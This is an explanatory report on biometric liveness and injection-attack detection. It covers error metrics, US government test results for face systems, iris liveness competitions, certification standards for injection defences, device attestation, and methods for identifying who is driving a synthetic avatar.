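APCER is measured for one type of attack at a time, which matters because a pooled error rate can hide a weakness. Suppose a system misses none of 900 prints and 40 of 100 masks. The pooled error rate is only 4%, but the APCER for masks is 40%, and an attacker can choose to use a mask. Many research papers go further and average APCER and BPCER into a single number. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the standard has abandoned this average, but they still report it so that readers can compare their results with older work.

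NIST sets its limit on a different rate, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which Temoshok and colleagues require to be below 0.07 for remote checks. The IAPAR is the share of attacks that get through the complete system, where a fake must pass liveness detection and also match the victim. For the same set of attacks, it therefore cannot be higher than the share that passes liveness detection alone. Tests must follow the 2023 edition of the ISO standard. For captures made in person, a human operator must do part of the detection by looking at the face or fingers for unnatural materials.

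A limit of 7% is undemanding. A service just inside it could accept nearly 70 of every 1,000 impostors who try a fake.

### The US tests of face systems

Homeland Security ran its first large public test of liveness detection, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, in 2024. The department selected six active and 15 passive systems, and about 660 volunteers took part. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that volunteers used the active systems live, while the passive systems analyzed images that staff had already collected. The benchmark was an error rate below 3% both for attacks and for real people.

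Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports more than 1,200 attacks. Even if one system had faced all of them, a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 1 in 400 attacks of the kinds tested. By contrast, one system erred on 88% of screen and print attacks, the cheapest kind, though the median error rate for these attacks was 2%.

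The testers ran each active system on iPhones and Android phones, for a total of 12 combinations. Ten met the benchmark against class A attacks, but only six met it against the harder fakes in classes B and C.

The active systems' security came with frequent refusals of real people. The median system accepted 85% of real people, the worst accepted 41%, and none met the benchmark. They took 22 to 40 seconds on average. They made errors on 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over, a gap that appeared in ten of the 12 combinations. The median passive system made no errors on real people, but the worst refused 38% of them.

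Passive detection did worse in the next test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025–26, whose matching results appear above. The Rally tested six active and 12 passive systems with 645 volunteers and three models of phone. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight passive systems met the minimum standard for real people, which was now a BPCER of 5%, but only one met the minimum for attacks. That system, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Paravision says the next-best passive system missed eight times as many attacks, which would be about 14%.

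Three of the active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, and two met the one for accepting real people. Only Idemia's met both. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies Identy.io's system as the most secure. It let no attack through, was the fastest of the active systems and satisfied 96.3% of its users, but it refused 6% of real people, above the 5% limit.

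Paravision concludes from its result that passive detection is no longer the weaker option. One system supports that claim, but 11 count against it. A buyer learns much more from a particular product's results than from whether it is called active or passive.

The three effort classes are also a poor guide to which fakes software will miss. Aware entered one active and one passive system. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the active system blocked every attack in classes A and B. The passive system blocked every attack in class C but still fell short of the required minimum for blocking attacks, so it must have missed some fakes in the lower-effort classes. The classes measure the attacker's effort and expense, and an expensive fake may still carry traces that a particular network has learned to detect.

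### What the rates mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1% of them are attackers who show the camera a fake. That makes 1,000 attackers and 99,000 real applicants. At the rates of the best passive system:

- Attackers who pass: 1,000 × 0.017 = 17
- Real people refused: 99,000 × 0.005 = 495

The system refuses 1,478 applicants in all, and a third of them are real people. The second figure is an upper estimate, because the BPCER was somewhere below 0.5%. The same sum for the two strongest active systems gives a very different balance:

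| System | Type | APCER | BPCER | Average time | Attackers who pass | Real people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 s | 17 | up to 495 |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 s | 33 | 4,752 |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 s | 0 | 5,940 |

Switching from Paravision's system to Identy.io's would stop 17 more attackers and refuse about 5,400 more real people, or about 320 for each additional attacker stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could steal and what happens to the people refused. A refusal does little harm if the person can try again or have a video call with a member of staff, but far more if they lose a pension payment.

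The results also depend on the share of attackers among applicants. If only 100 of 100,000 applicants are attackers, Paravision's system lets about two of them through and refuses up to 500 real people. At 500, real people make up about five of every six refusals. Staff who review the refusals would mostly meet honest applicants, and might well start to approve people without checking them carefully.

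The 17 could be too high, because each fake must also match the portrait on the document, which will stop some of them. It could also be too low, because real attackers may use a different mix of fakes from the testers and may try more than once. An attacker with a 1.7% chance on each try would succeed about 16% of the time in ten independent tries, so limits on repeated attempts matter as much as small differences in APCER.

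### Dim light and different phones

The passive results from 2024 came from well-lit photographs taken under staff supervision. Howard and colleagues, from the laboratory that runs the US tests, wanted to test passive systems without good lighting or supervision. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and gave the images to nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to refuse 1% of real people.

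Some volunteers posed in office lighting with a staff member guiding them, and then in near darkness. All of them also used an app that took the picture automatically, with only on-screen instructions to guide them. Howard and colleagues checked whether each system kept its BPCER, the share of real people wrongly flagged as fakes, below 3% on the phone where it performed worst. Seven of the nine systems did so in office light, four with the automatic app, and only one in low light.

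Some failure rates were very high. One system refused nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of people who used an iPhone 14 and 4% of those who used a Samsung phone. Another refused up to 44% of people even in office light. Across the whole test, the choice of phone mattered nearly as much as the choice of vendor.

Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of the conditions from those of the particular products. For a typical system, it predicts a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. At those rates, about 1,400, 2,800 and 5,300 of the 99,000 real applicants in the example would be refused.

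The experiment included no attacks, so it cannot show directly that dim light helps an impostor, but it suggests that dim light could help indirectly. Almost all of a service's users are genuine, and their complaints about being rejected put pressure on the operator to loosen the threshold. A looser threshold lets through more fakes in every condition, including good light. NIST's requirement that services assess their systems under conditions close to real use therefore matters, because a threshold that works in the laboratory may not work for customers at home in the evening.

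### The iris competitions

Iris liveness detection has no public test on the scale of the Rally. The main evidence comes from LivDet-Iris, a competition that universities have organised every two or three years since 2013. The organisers describe the sixth edition in IAPR's *Competitions* and say the series is the only regular independent evaluation of its kind that they know of.

The first edition used printed irises and patterned contact lenses. The prints were realistic attacks because the organisers had first used them to fool a commercial iris system. Czajka and Bowyer (2018) note in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* that the lenses were already harder to detect than the prints. The 2015 figures below come from the same paper, and the others come from Biometric Update's *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress* (2020).

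| Edition | Best APCER | Best BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| 2015 | 5.48% | 1.68% |
| 2017 | 14.71% | 3.36% |
| 2020 | 59.1% | 0.46% |

Summaries of the early editions give different figures, and Czajka and Bowyer report 9.98% and 12.18% for 2013. Whichever figures are used, there is a jump in 2020, when the winner, a Chilean team, missed more than half of the attacks.

A change in the test explains the worse result better than a decline in the software over three years. In 2017, entrants could train on images supplied with the test set. The 2020 edition, described in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Das, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), had no training set, so entrants had to bring detectors trained on other data. Its fakes also included images of dead people's eyes. A real scanner faces the same problem, so the poor figure from 2020 is probably a better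 guide to practice than the good one from 2015. The very low BPCER also suggests that the winner's threshold strongly favoured accepting people. A stricter threshold would have caught more fakes, but these two numbers don't show how many.

The newest edition, in 2025, focused on unfamiliar attacks. One task used attacks that a payments company had seen or expected, including paper prints, e-book readers and dolls' eyes. A second used irises that deep-learning models had blended from two people. The third tested whether detectors trained on old contact lenses could recognise newly manufactured ones, which have finer printing and several layers of texture.

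Dermalog, a German biometrics company, won all three tasks (Biometric Update, *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*, 2025). Its accuracy on the newer lenses was 99.99%. The organisers concluded that the best current software can handle such lenses, but that the payment attacks and the blended irises remain difficult. Dermalog also did well in a separate trial with real people and physical fakes, where it was the only entrant. Its competitors in the other tasks were half a dozen university teams, so the results show what one good product can do but provide little evidence about the scanners people actually use.

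### Detectors that use generative models

Fakes are slow to make and photograph, so researchers have few images to train on. To get around the shortage, they can use generative models to produce more pictures of fakes, or to learn what real irises look like and treat anything else as suspect. Both research groups below come from universities that were runners-up in the 2025 competition.

Yadav and Ross, at Michigan State University, built a model that takes a picture of an eye and redraws it as a printed eye or as an eye behind a patterned contact lens. They trained five detectors on real images from the 2017 competition, and then again with 7,780 generated images of each kind added. To compare the results, they set every detector to refuse 1% of real eyes and counted the attacks it caught.

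On images from the 2020 competition, excluding those of dead eyes, all five detectors improved by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points. The best one rose from 75.7% to 83.2%, so it still missed about one attack in six. The paper's abstract gives a rise from 93.41% to 98.72% for the same test, but in the paper's tables those figures belong to an older, easier set of images. On the 2020 images, that detector rose from 70.15% to 70.88%.

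Generated images made the largest difference when real ones were scarce. With only about 3,200 real training images, the same detector caught 21% of the attacks from 2020, and adding generated images raised this to 53%. But they lowered another detector's rate from 27% to 15%.

Yadav and Ross also repeatedly trained their generator on its own output. The third generation of images looked less realistic than the first but was better for training detectors, perhaps because it was more varied. By the fifth generation, both realism and detection were worse than with the first.

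All of these generated fakes were prints and lenses, which the detectors had already been trained on. More examples of a familiar attack help somewhat with a new printer or brand of lens, but they don't train a detector on a new type of attack. Yadav and Ross report that detection fell to about 85% when they removed every lens image from the training data. The size of the drop is unclear because their tables list the starting rate for a different set of images.

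Sharma and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi and a Norwegian university, measured the same problem more thoroughly. They trained each of five standard networks on every type of attack except one, then tested it on the missing type. Contact lenses were by far the worst case. Networks trained without them classified between 96% and 99% of them as natural eyes.

Their own detector, Diff-IrisPAD, takes the second approach and trains only on real irises, using about 28,000 images. The software degrades each image with noise, blur and a loss of resolution, and a diffusion model learns to restore the original. To check a new image, the software degrades and restores it in the same way, then measures how much the result differs from the original. Because the model trained only on real irises, it should restore them well and fakes badly. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold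 to reject roughly 10% of real irises, again without using any attacks.

| Attack type | Missed by five networks that had not seen it | Missed by Diff-IrisPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Contact lenses | 96–99% | 82% |
| Generated irises | 46–60% | 83% |
| Prints | 15–44% | 47% |
| Electronic displays | 10–41% | 39% |
| Dead eyes | 35–62% | 4% |
| Real eyes refused | 0.5–5% | 11% |

Sharma and colleagues argue that a detector trained without attacks, such as Diff-IrisPAD, is better suited to attacks nobody has seen before. Their results only partly support this. Diff-IrisPAD is far better than the ordinary networks on dead eyes, and it clearly beats two earlier detectors also trained without attacks. But it is worse than the ordinary networks on generated irises and no better on prints, and it rejects at least twice as many real people as they do. Across all types, it missed half of the attacks. It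 does little better than chance on lenses, flagging 18% of them and 11% of natural eyes.

The method is weak against good imitations because a model that has learned what iris texture looks like will restore those too. Patterned lenses and generated irises are both designed to imitate that texture.

These results can be reconciled with Dermalog's 99.99%. The competition tested whether detectors could cope with newer lenses, while a commercial developer has good reason to train on older ones. The networks that Sharma and colleagues tested had not been trained on lenses at all. Software can apparently learn to catch a type of fake very reliably once its developers have examples, but it may miss almost all of them before that. This is serious for a system that relies on deduplication, because anyone who uses such a fake to enrol twice before then stays enrolled twice until someone searches the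 old records again.

The failure on generated irises matters less when an attacker has to show the iris to a working scanner. A generated iris is a digital file, so the attacker must print or display it, and the print or screen lacks depth, reflects light differently from a real eye and shows a pupil that doesn't move. If the file can enter the system after the camera, those signs are absent and the software can analyze only the iris texture.

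## Generated video fed into the data stream

Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that showing a screen to a camera degrades the picture, and that the best current liveness detection systems easily detect it. An injection attack avoids both problems by replacing the camera's images with false ones before the software computes a template. The false video never passes through the camera's lens, so it has no screen glare, pixel grid or paper texture for the software to find.

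Tests of liveness detection reveal little about this danger. The European specification on injection, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, refers to nine points where someone can attack a biometric system. The ISO standards behind ordinary liveness tests cover only the first, the camera, but injection happens at the second. A product can therefore block every mask and screen in testing even if nobody has tried to inject a video into it.

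Injection is also easier to repeat. An attacker who uses masks has to make one for each victim and hold it up each time, while an attacker who has found a way into the data stream can reuse it. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warn in *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* that attacks on video checks scale at little risk to attackers, who can easily hide their identity. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, a test company, says in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026) that injection is probably slightly harder to set up at first than a presentation attack.

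Attackers can inject false documents as well as false faces. ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, requires services that read a passport's chip to guard against attackers injecting chip data they copied earlier. ETSI says this can be difficult if the chip has no feature that reveals clones.

### Checking the route and checking the content

A defence can test how the data arrived or what it shows. In the European specification, the route is called an "injection attack method" and the false image or video an "injection attack instrument".

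Software checks the video's route by looking for signs that the camera is really a program, that the phone is simulated on a computer, or that someone has removed the protections in the phone's operating system. Encryption and digital signatures can protect the data on its way to the service. Used alone, these checks miss a false face captured by a real camera, such as one on a screen filmed by an unmodified phone. They may also be running on a phone that the attacker controls, where they can detect only the kinds of tampering their developers anticipated. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first draft of an international standard, states that an app cannot verify with certainty that its data came from the trusted camera.

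Software checks the content for flaws such as blur around the mouth or a resolution that the camera should not produce. Used alone, this check misses forgeries without detectable flaws. It can also miss genuine footage of the victim from an earlier session, which has no signs of forgery.

Random instructions make old recordings much less useful. If a service asks people to turn their head right then left, or left then right, an attacker with a recording of one sequence has an even chance of success. ISO/IEC suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. Five different movements can be arranged in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so a single recording would fit only 1 session in 120. The server has to choose the sequence and encrypt it, or the attacker could learn or change it in advance.

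This calculation assumes the attacker prepares the video beforehand. ISO/IEC reasoned in April 2025 that fakes generated live usually have many detectable defects, so random instructions would force attackers to use worse material. The animated heads described earlier weaken that argument, although software may still be able to find flaws in their images.

The service can also tell the phone's camera to change focus and check that the picture changes to match, or compare movement in the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor. An attacker then has to imitate the phone's behaviour as well as the face. Developers have more control over the camera and motion sensor in a mobile app than on a web page.

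ISO/IEC recommends combining checks on the route and the content, since each can catch attacks that the other misses. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, together they would miss 1%. The combined miss rate would probably be higher in practice, because an attacker skilled enough to hide the route may also be able to produce or buy a better fake.

Content checks are a particularly weak defence for irises. In the experiment described above, detectors often missed generated irises. Those irises were digital files, so the results fairly indicate what might happen if someone injected them. Protecting the data's route from the scanner therefore matters more for an iris system. This is easier for an operator with its own scanner than for a bank that depends on its customers' phones. The operator can, for instance, have the scanner sign each capture, as World's Orb does.

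### What NIST requires and what it recommends

In July 2025, NIST added a section on injection and forged media to its rules for opening accounts. Temoshok and colleagues apply the section to all remote checks, including those where a staff member watches by video.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Technical controls that increase confidence that the media comes from a genuine sensor | Mandatory |
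| Analysis of all submitted media for signs of tampering or forgery | Mandatory |
| Authenticated and protected channels for exchanging data | Mandatory |
| Staff training in the signs of manipulated video | Mandatory in attended sessions |
| Random cues, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face | Mandatory in attended sessions |
| A passive means of detecting forged media in every capture | Recommended |
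| Authentication of the sensor, or device attestation | Recommended |
| A search for signatures of known generative-AI tools | Recommended |
| Human review to correct errors in automated analysis | Recommended |

The rule on genuine sensors requires a service to have some technical evidence that a real camera produced the images, but the service's own app can gather that evidence by looking for signs of tampering. NIST recommends but does not require device attestation, a cryptographic statement by a device about its own hardware and software, which would usually be harder to fake. The protected channel prevents changes to the data in transit, but it does not stop false video that enters before encryption.

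NIST also sets no limit on the share of injection attacks a service can miss, although it sets a 7% limit for presentation attacks. A service has to test its image analysis on forged and genuine media, record how many forgeries it misses, and disclose the figure to organisations that rely on its checks if they ask. Two services could both comply even if one missed ten times as many forgeries as the other, so those organisations need to ask for the figure.

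It makes sense that the search for AI signatures is only a recommendation, because such a search depends on knowing the tools.

Liveness detection and live capture of documents give some protection because an injected video also has to get past them, but NIST says they "are not sufficient to address all possible cases". Carta tells test laboratories and their customers that no system is invulnerable.

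### How the European specification works

CEN, the European standards committee, published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. It defines injection attacks, describes defences and sets out how a laboratory should test them. It applies to any biometric, including the iris, although Carta says faces are the main target for now. CEN limited the specification's validity to three years at first and planned to ask members after two years whether to turn it into a full European standard.

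The specification excludes presentation attacks, so a buyer needs separate evidence for those. It also does not evaluate how well a developer has implemented cryptographic mechanisms, such as the secure chips that hold keys. This gap is awkward because ISO/IEC says that defences of the data stream usually depend on cryptography. A laboratory can test whether its own attacks succeed, but it does not have to examine the mechanism that stopped them.

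There are three levels of test. The figures below come from ISO/IEC's draft, which builds on the European text and may differ from it in detail.

| Level | Types of false media | Injection methods | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | A declaration by the developer, or 2–3 person-days at a test centre |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

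A product can therefore reach the Basic level without being tested against any attacks. At the higher levels, the laboratory must include some attacks that are not listed in the description of the product's defences.

If an attack succeeds, the laboratory tries to repeat it and then scores its difficulty. It adds points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment needed, for the difficulty of accessing the product and the victim's biometric data, and for any human supervision. Each criterion counts once for discovering the attack and once for repeating it. A total of 10 to 19 points makes an attack basic, 20 to 29 enhanced basic, 30 to 39 substantial, and 40 or more high.

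Suppose an expert takes three weeks to develop an attack and less than a day to repeat it, using ordinary equipment and a face photograph from the internet:

- Time: 6 + 3 = 9
- Expertise: 5 + 4 = 9
- Everything else: 0
- Total: 18, a basic attack

A trained operator watching remotely would have added 5 points, for a total of 23. If the attack instead needed an iris image that the victim had to help capture, it would score 8 more points in each phase, for a total of 34. An attack requiring the same technical skill would then count as substantial only because iris images are harder to get. A leak of iris images would lower the score, even if the product stayed the same.

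A product fails if the laboratory finds and repeats an attack rated at or below the level of the test. An attack rated above that level counts as residual risk, so a product can pass at the Substantial level even if the laboratory has beaten it with a high-rated attack. Because the developer may keep the report private, a careful buyer would ask to see it.

The laboratory must also run at least 300 genuine transactions. ISO/IEC recommends that a product refuse no more than 15% of them, which is three times the US Rally's limit. At a 15% refusal rate, a service with 99,000 real applicants would refuse 14,850 of them.

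### Where standards and certification stand

The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still being prepared. Comments on the first draft closed in June 2025, and a year later the project page, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, still listed the standard as a working draft. The test company iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post that iBeta sponsored. Allgrove said in February 2026 that a mature standard would probably take almost two more years. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts were still discussing a minimum list of attack methods in July. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would cover tests of whether software can recognise the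 fakes themselves.

Although CEN/TS 18099 is provisional, ETSI's standard for remote identity checks requires testing against it from the end of 2026, according to ANSSI and BSI. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports the same deadline for qualified trust service providers, the companies that EU law allows to issue the most trusted electronic signatures and certificates. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's standard binding, with changes, when these companies verify people for certificates, but it applies only from 19 August 2027.

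The EU is also introducing a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds a person's official identity data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) applies ETSI's standard when people open a wallet remotely with a less secure electronic identity. If the process uses an identity document, it must read the portrait from the document's chip and authenticate the chip. This makes it much harder to swap in another portrait, but it doesn't show that the selfie came from a camera. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, which draws partly on a vendor's blog, the injection defences used in remote sign-up will need a High-level certificate.

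In July 2025, ANSSI and BSI complained that test specifications were neither widely available nor consistent across Europe. Since then, iBeta has begun testing up to the High level, in June 2026, and *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026) reports that the number of qualified laboratories is growing. More laboratories alone will not make results comparable, because each one chooses its own attacks.

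In the United States, the Kantara Initiative certifies services against NIST's guidelines. In March 2026 it published criteria for the new rules on opening accounts, and it now offers assessments against them, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Certificates under the previous edition remain valid, and holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch, so a service may hold a valid Kantara certificate without having shown that it meets the new rules on injection. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, has added injection requirements to its certification of biometric components, according to Allgrove.

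### What a result of 0% shows

Published laboratory results tend to be perfect. From May to August 2025, BixeLab tested the web, Android and iPhone versions of Oz Forensics' software. The attacks used still images, passport photographs, recorded and generated video, live streams and blends of two faces. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* reports that each version blocked every attack and rejected no real users. The article takes these figures from a post by Oz Forensics and does not give the number of attempts.

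If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. Thirty failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of almost 10%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. The same limit applies to refusals of real users. If BixeLab ran the 300 genuine transactions in ISO/IEC's draft, a refusal rate of 0% would show only that the product refuses fewer than about 1 in 100 people like those in the test.

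Even this calculation is generous for the attacks, because attempts in a laboratory are not independent. A product that recognises one route may block a hundred different videos sent by that route, but those failures are little evidence about any other route. The laboratory is looking for one attack that works and can be repeated, not estimating a rate, and ISO/IEC's draft defines error rates only for real users. A score of 0% means the laboratory found no such attack in the time it had.

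This evidence is still useful because it shows that the tested version stopped a range of known attacks, and a product that cannot do so is unfit for use. It does not cover routes the laboratory did not try or attacks that appeared later. Allgrove, whose company sells such tests, says that the tests give less assurance over time and that developers need to repeat them regularly. Allgrove has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound because both attacks and products keep changing.

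Other successes follow the same pattern. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia's product also blocked every attack. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, reports a High-level certificate for ShareID, and Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports a Substantial-level one for Unissey. Unissey's certificate came from CLR Labs, whose director, Carta, also edits the specification the lab tests against.

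Developers decide which of these results to publish, and they have little reason to announce failures. The US government tested many liveness products in the same trial and found that their performance varied widely. A similar public trial of injection defences would be far more informative than announcements by successful vendors.

### How common the attacks are

The most striking figures for the growth of injection attacks come from companies with something to sell. Carta cites iProov, which sells face verification, for a 783% rise in 2024, and Gartner, a research and advisory firm, for a 200% rise in 2023. A 783% rise means nearly nine times as many attacks, but without a starting number, that could be from 12 to 106 or from 12,000 to 106,000.

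A vendor's count can also grow without any change in attackers' behaviour, for example if the vendor gains customers, improves its detection or starts to count repeated attempts separately. The count excludes attacks that the vendor's software missed, and a blocked attempt causes no direct loss. A biometrics industry report by Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence, aimed at companies that buy and sell these defences, forecasts more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028.

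Allgrove says that several online communities share information on how to carry out injection attacks, and that one has 45,000 users. This suggests considerable interest, but many of those users may never attack anyone.

Police and financial regulators are better placed to measure harm because they can record losses and confirmed cases. The Hong Kong police case involving online loans is stronger evidence than any of these growth rates, but one case cannot show how often criminals try this or how often they succeed.

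An iBeta manager calls the Arup fraud a turning point in how seriously organisations took injection, although the fraud involved no biometric check. The published figures support the claim that injection is a real and probably growing threat, but not a precise growth rate or an estimate of the share of bank applications that involve an injected face.

### The cost of trusting the phone

Device attestation offers stronger evidence about how the video reached the service. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the phone. When someone opens an account, the service sends the phone a new random number. The phone returns a description of its hardware and software together with that number, all signed with the secret key, and the service checks the signature using the manufacturer's public certificate. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an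 old statement.

The statement usually covers the phone, not each image from its camera, so for now it is good but incomplete evidence that a picture is genuine. The experts in Biometric Update's July report say that attestation by the camera's internal software is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected, and the experts expect customer demand, rather than regulation, to change that.

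Requiring attestation would shut out some honest people. An old phone may lack the necessary hardware or no longer receive security updates. Some owners replace their phone's operating system for privacy or to keep an old model working, which can look like an attacker's tampering to the service. Allgrove says that most injection attacks target Android devices. If services responded with stricter rules for Android, much of the burden would fall on people with cheap phones.

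Suppose that 3% of the 99,000 real applicants in the earlier example had phones that could not pass attestation. The service would stop 2,970 honest people at this step, almost three times the number of attackers in the example. The 3% is invented, but a service can measure its own figure before it makes attestation compulsory. Temoshok and colleagues already require it to assess its biometric checks on the kinds of device its users are likely to have.

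Attestation may show that a phone is genuine and unmodified, but not which member of a household is holding it. If a service blocks a shared phone after one person commits fraud, it may also block relatives who use the phone honestly.

People whose phones fail the automated check need another way to prove who they are. Temoshok and colleagues recommend trusted referees, who are trained staff who can help people such as those with limited access to computing devices. Referees cost more than an automated check, but a cheaper alternative with weaker security would undo much of the benefit, because attackers could claim to have an old phone in order to use it.

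Attestation also makes the service depend on phone manufacturers, which decide which models can produce a valid statement, how long each model receives updates and which operating systems count as unmodified. If someone extracts the keys from a popular model, the service must either turn away every owner of that model or accept statements it can no longer trust.

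## Checking who is driving an avatar

A genuine, unmodified phone can still send a synthetic face, because its owner may have chosen to appear as an avatar. Some video-call systems use avatars to save bandwidth. They send one picture of the speaker and a small amount of data about facial movement, and software at the other end rebuilds the talking face. Virtual-reality (VR) headsets need avatars because the headset hides much of the wearer's face. In both cases the picture is synthetic even when the rightful owner is using the avatar, so a perfect deepfake detector would flag both the owner and an impostor.

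A useful check has to compare the person the avatar looks like (the target) with the person whose movements control it (the driver). In ordinary use they are the same person. In an impersonation, someone else drives the avatar, but the face on screen still closely resembles the target. A service can try to identify the driver from the avatar's movements, or it can check the person at the camera or in the headset.

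### Recognising people by how their faces move

*Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, published in 2024 by Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, presented the first movement-based method. It starts from the observation that people talk and emote in their own ways. One person might raise one eyebrow more than the other, and another might smile a lot while talking. Psychologists had already found that viewers can tell people apart when each person's movements are shown on the same average head.

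The NVIDIA group recorded 46 people on video calls, in pairs, chatting freely and reciting short passages. They added 115 actors from two existing collections and used three avatar generators to make more than 650,000 synthetic videos, in which people drove their own likeness or somebody else's. Their software marks 126 points, called landmarks, on the face in each frame and measures the distance between every pair of them. A neural network turns 71 frames of these distances into a single vector. They trained the network to produce similar vectors for clips with the same driver, whatever face they show, and dissimilar vectors for clips with different drivers. Training also treats a clip with shuffled frames as if it had a different driver, which encourages the network to use the sequence of movements and not just a typical smile.

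Researchers in this field report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen genuine comparison a higher score than a randomly chosen impostor comparison. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 35 people who were not in the training data, the NVIDIA method averaged 0.85. Two deepfake detectors that also rely on personal mannerisms scored 0.67 to 0.73 on the same task. The NVIDIA method did worse on people with less expressive faces.

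### The Madrid experiment

Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues (2025) at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid had trouble reproducing this work. In *Is It Really You?*, they report that NVIDIA had not released its code and that most research groups lack the processors to train such a model. They built a lighter system that trains in about two hours on one graphics card, and published it with their data.

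They used the same two collections of actors' recordings, CREMA-D and RAVDESS. CREMA-D has 91 actors, who each speak 12 set sentences in up to six emotional states. RAVDESS has 24 actors, who speak two set statements with eight emotions. For each actor, the group chose one picture, usually a frontal face with a neutral expression, and animated it with a single generator. They used the actor's own recordings to drive the genuine avatars and other actors' recordings to drive impostor avatars with the same face.

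The software works on clips of 50 frames, a little under two seconds:

1. It finds 109 landmarks in each frame. It measures their positions from the tip of the nose and scales them by the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, so that the place and size of the face drop out.
2. It joins neighbouring landmarks into a mesh of triangles. A graph network, which is a neural network for data of this shape, updates the numbers at each point from those of its neighbours. After three rounds, each point carries information about the region around it.
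3. It condenses each frame into one vector, then combines the 50 vectors into one for the clip, giving more weight to some frames than to others.

The extra weight usually went to frames with distinctive gestures, such as a raised eyebrow or a wide mouth movement. The group tested the system by comparing a genuine clip of an avatar with other genuine clips and with impostor clips of the same avatar. No actor in the test had appeared in training.

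| Training data | AUC on CREMA-D avatars | AUC on RAVDESS avatars |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| RAVDESS | 78.8% | 69.9% |
| Both | 83.3% | 74.7% |

Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues summarise these results as approaching 80%. They also argue that mixing the two collections helps, but the table supports this only weakly, because training on both did no better on RAVDESS than training on CREMA-D alone. RAVDESS has just 24 actors, and only some of them were in the test, so one or two people with similar mannerisms could shift its figures by several points.

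The group also ran the system on the original recordings, without avatars, and the AUC was again at most about 83%. This suggests that the generator preserved most of the movement the system can use, even though it sometimes softened a frown or got the mouth slightly wrong. A more faithful generator would probably not make this system much more accurate.

### What an AUC of 80% would mean for an account

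An AUC of 80% means that in one random pairing out of five, the impostor scores higher than the owner. It does not say how many people a service would wrongly accept or reject, because that depends on the threshold. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of owners and impostors form two bell curves of equal width. The AUC then fixes the distance *d* between the two averages, in standard deviations:

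AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.80 gives *d* = 1.19, so the curves overlap heavily. The error rates follow from where the service puts its threshold:

| Aim of the threshold | Owners rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 28% | 28% |
| Reject only 5% of owners | 5% | 68% |
| Accept only 1 impostor in 10,000 | 99.4% | 0.01% |

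The last two rows use NIST's figures for logins. A system with this AUC could meet either figure, but only by missing the other by a wide margin. The real distributions will not be exactly normal, but no plausible shape would close a gap this large.

The check would also be a poor way to detect impostors. Suppose a company holds 1,000 calls with avatars, and an impostor is driving the avatar in one of them. If the software is set so that false alarms and misses are equally likely, it would raise about 276 false alarms and have more than a one in four chance of missing the impostor. At most, it could add a little weight to other evidence. For example, when a colleague on screen asks for money, an alert could prompt the employee to call them back on a known number.

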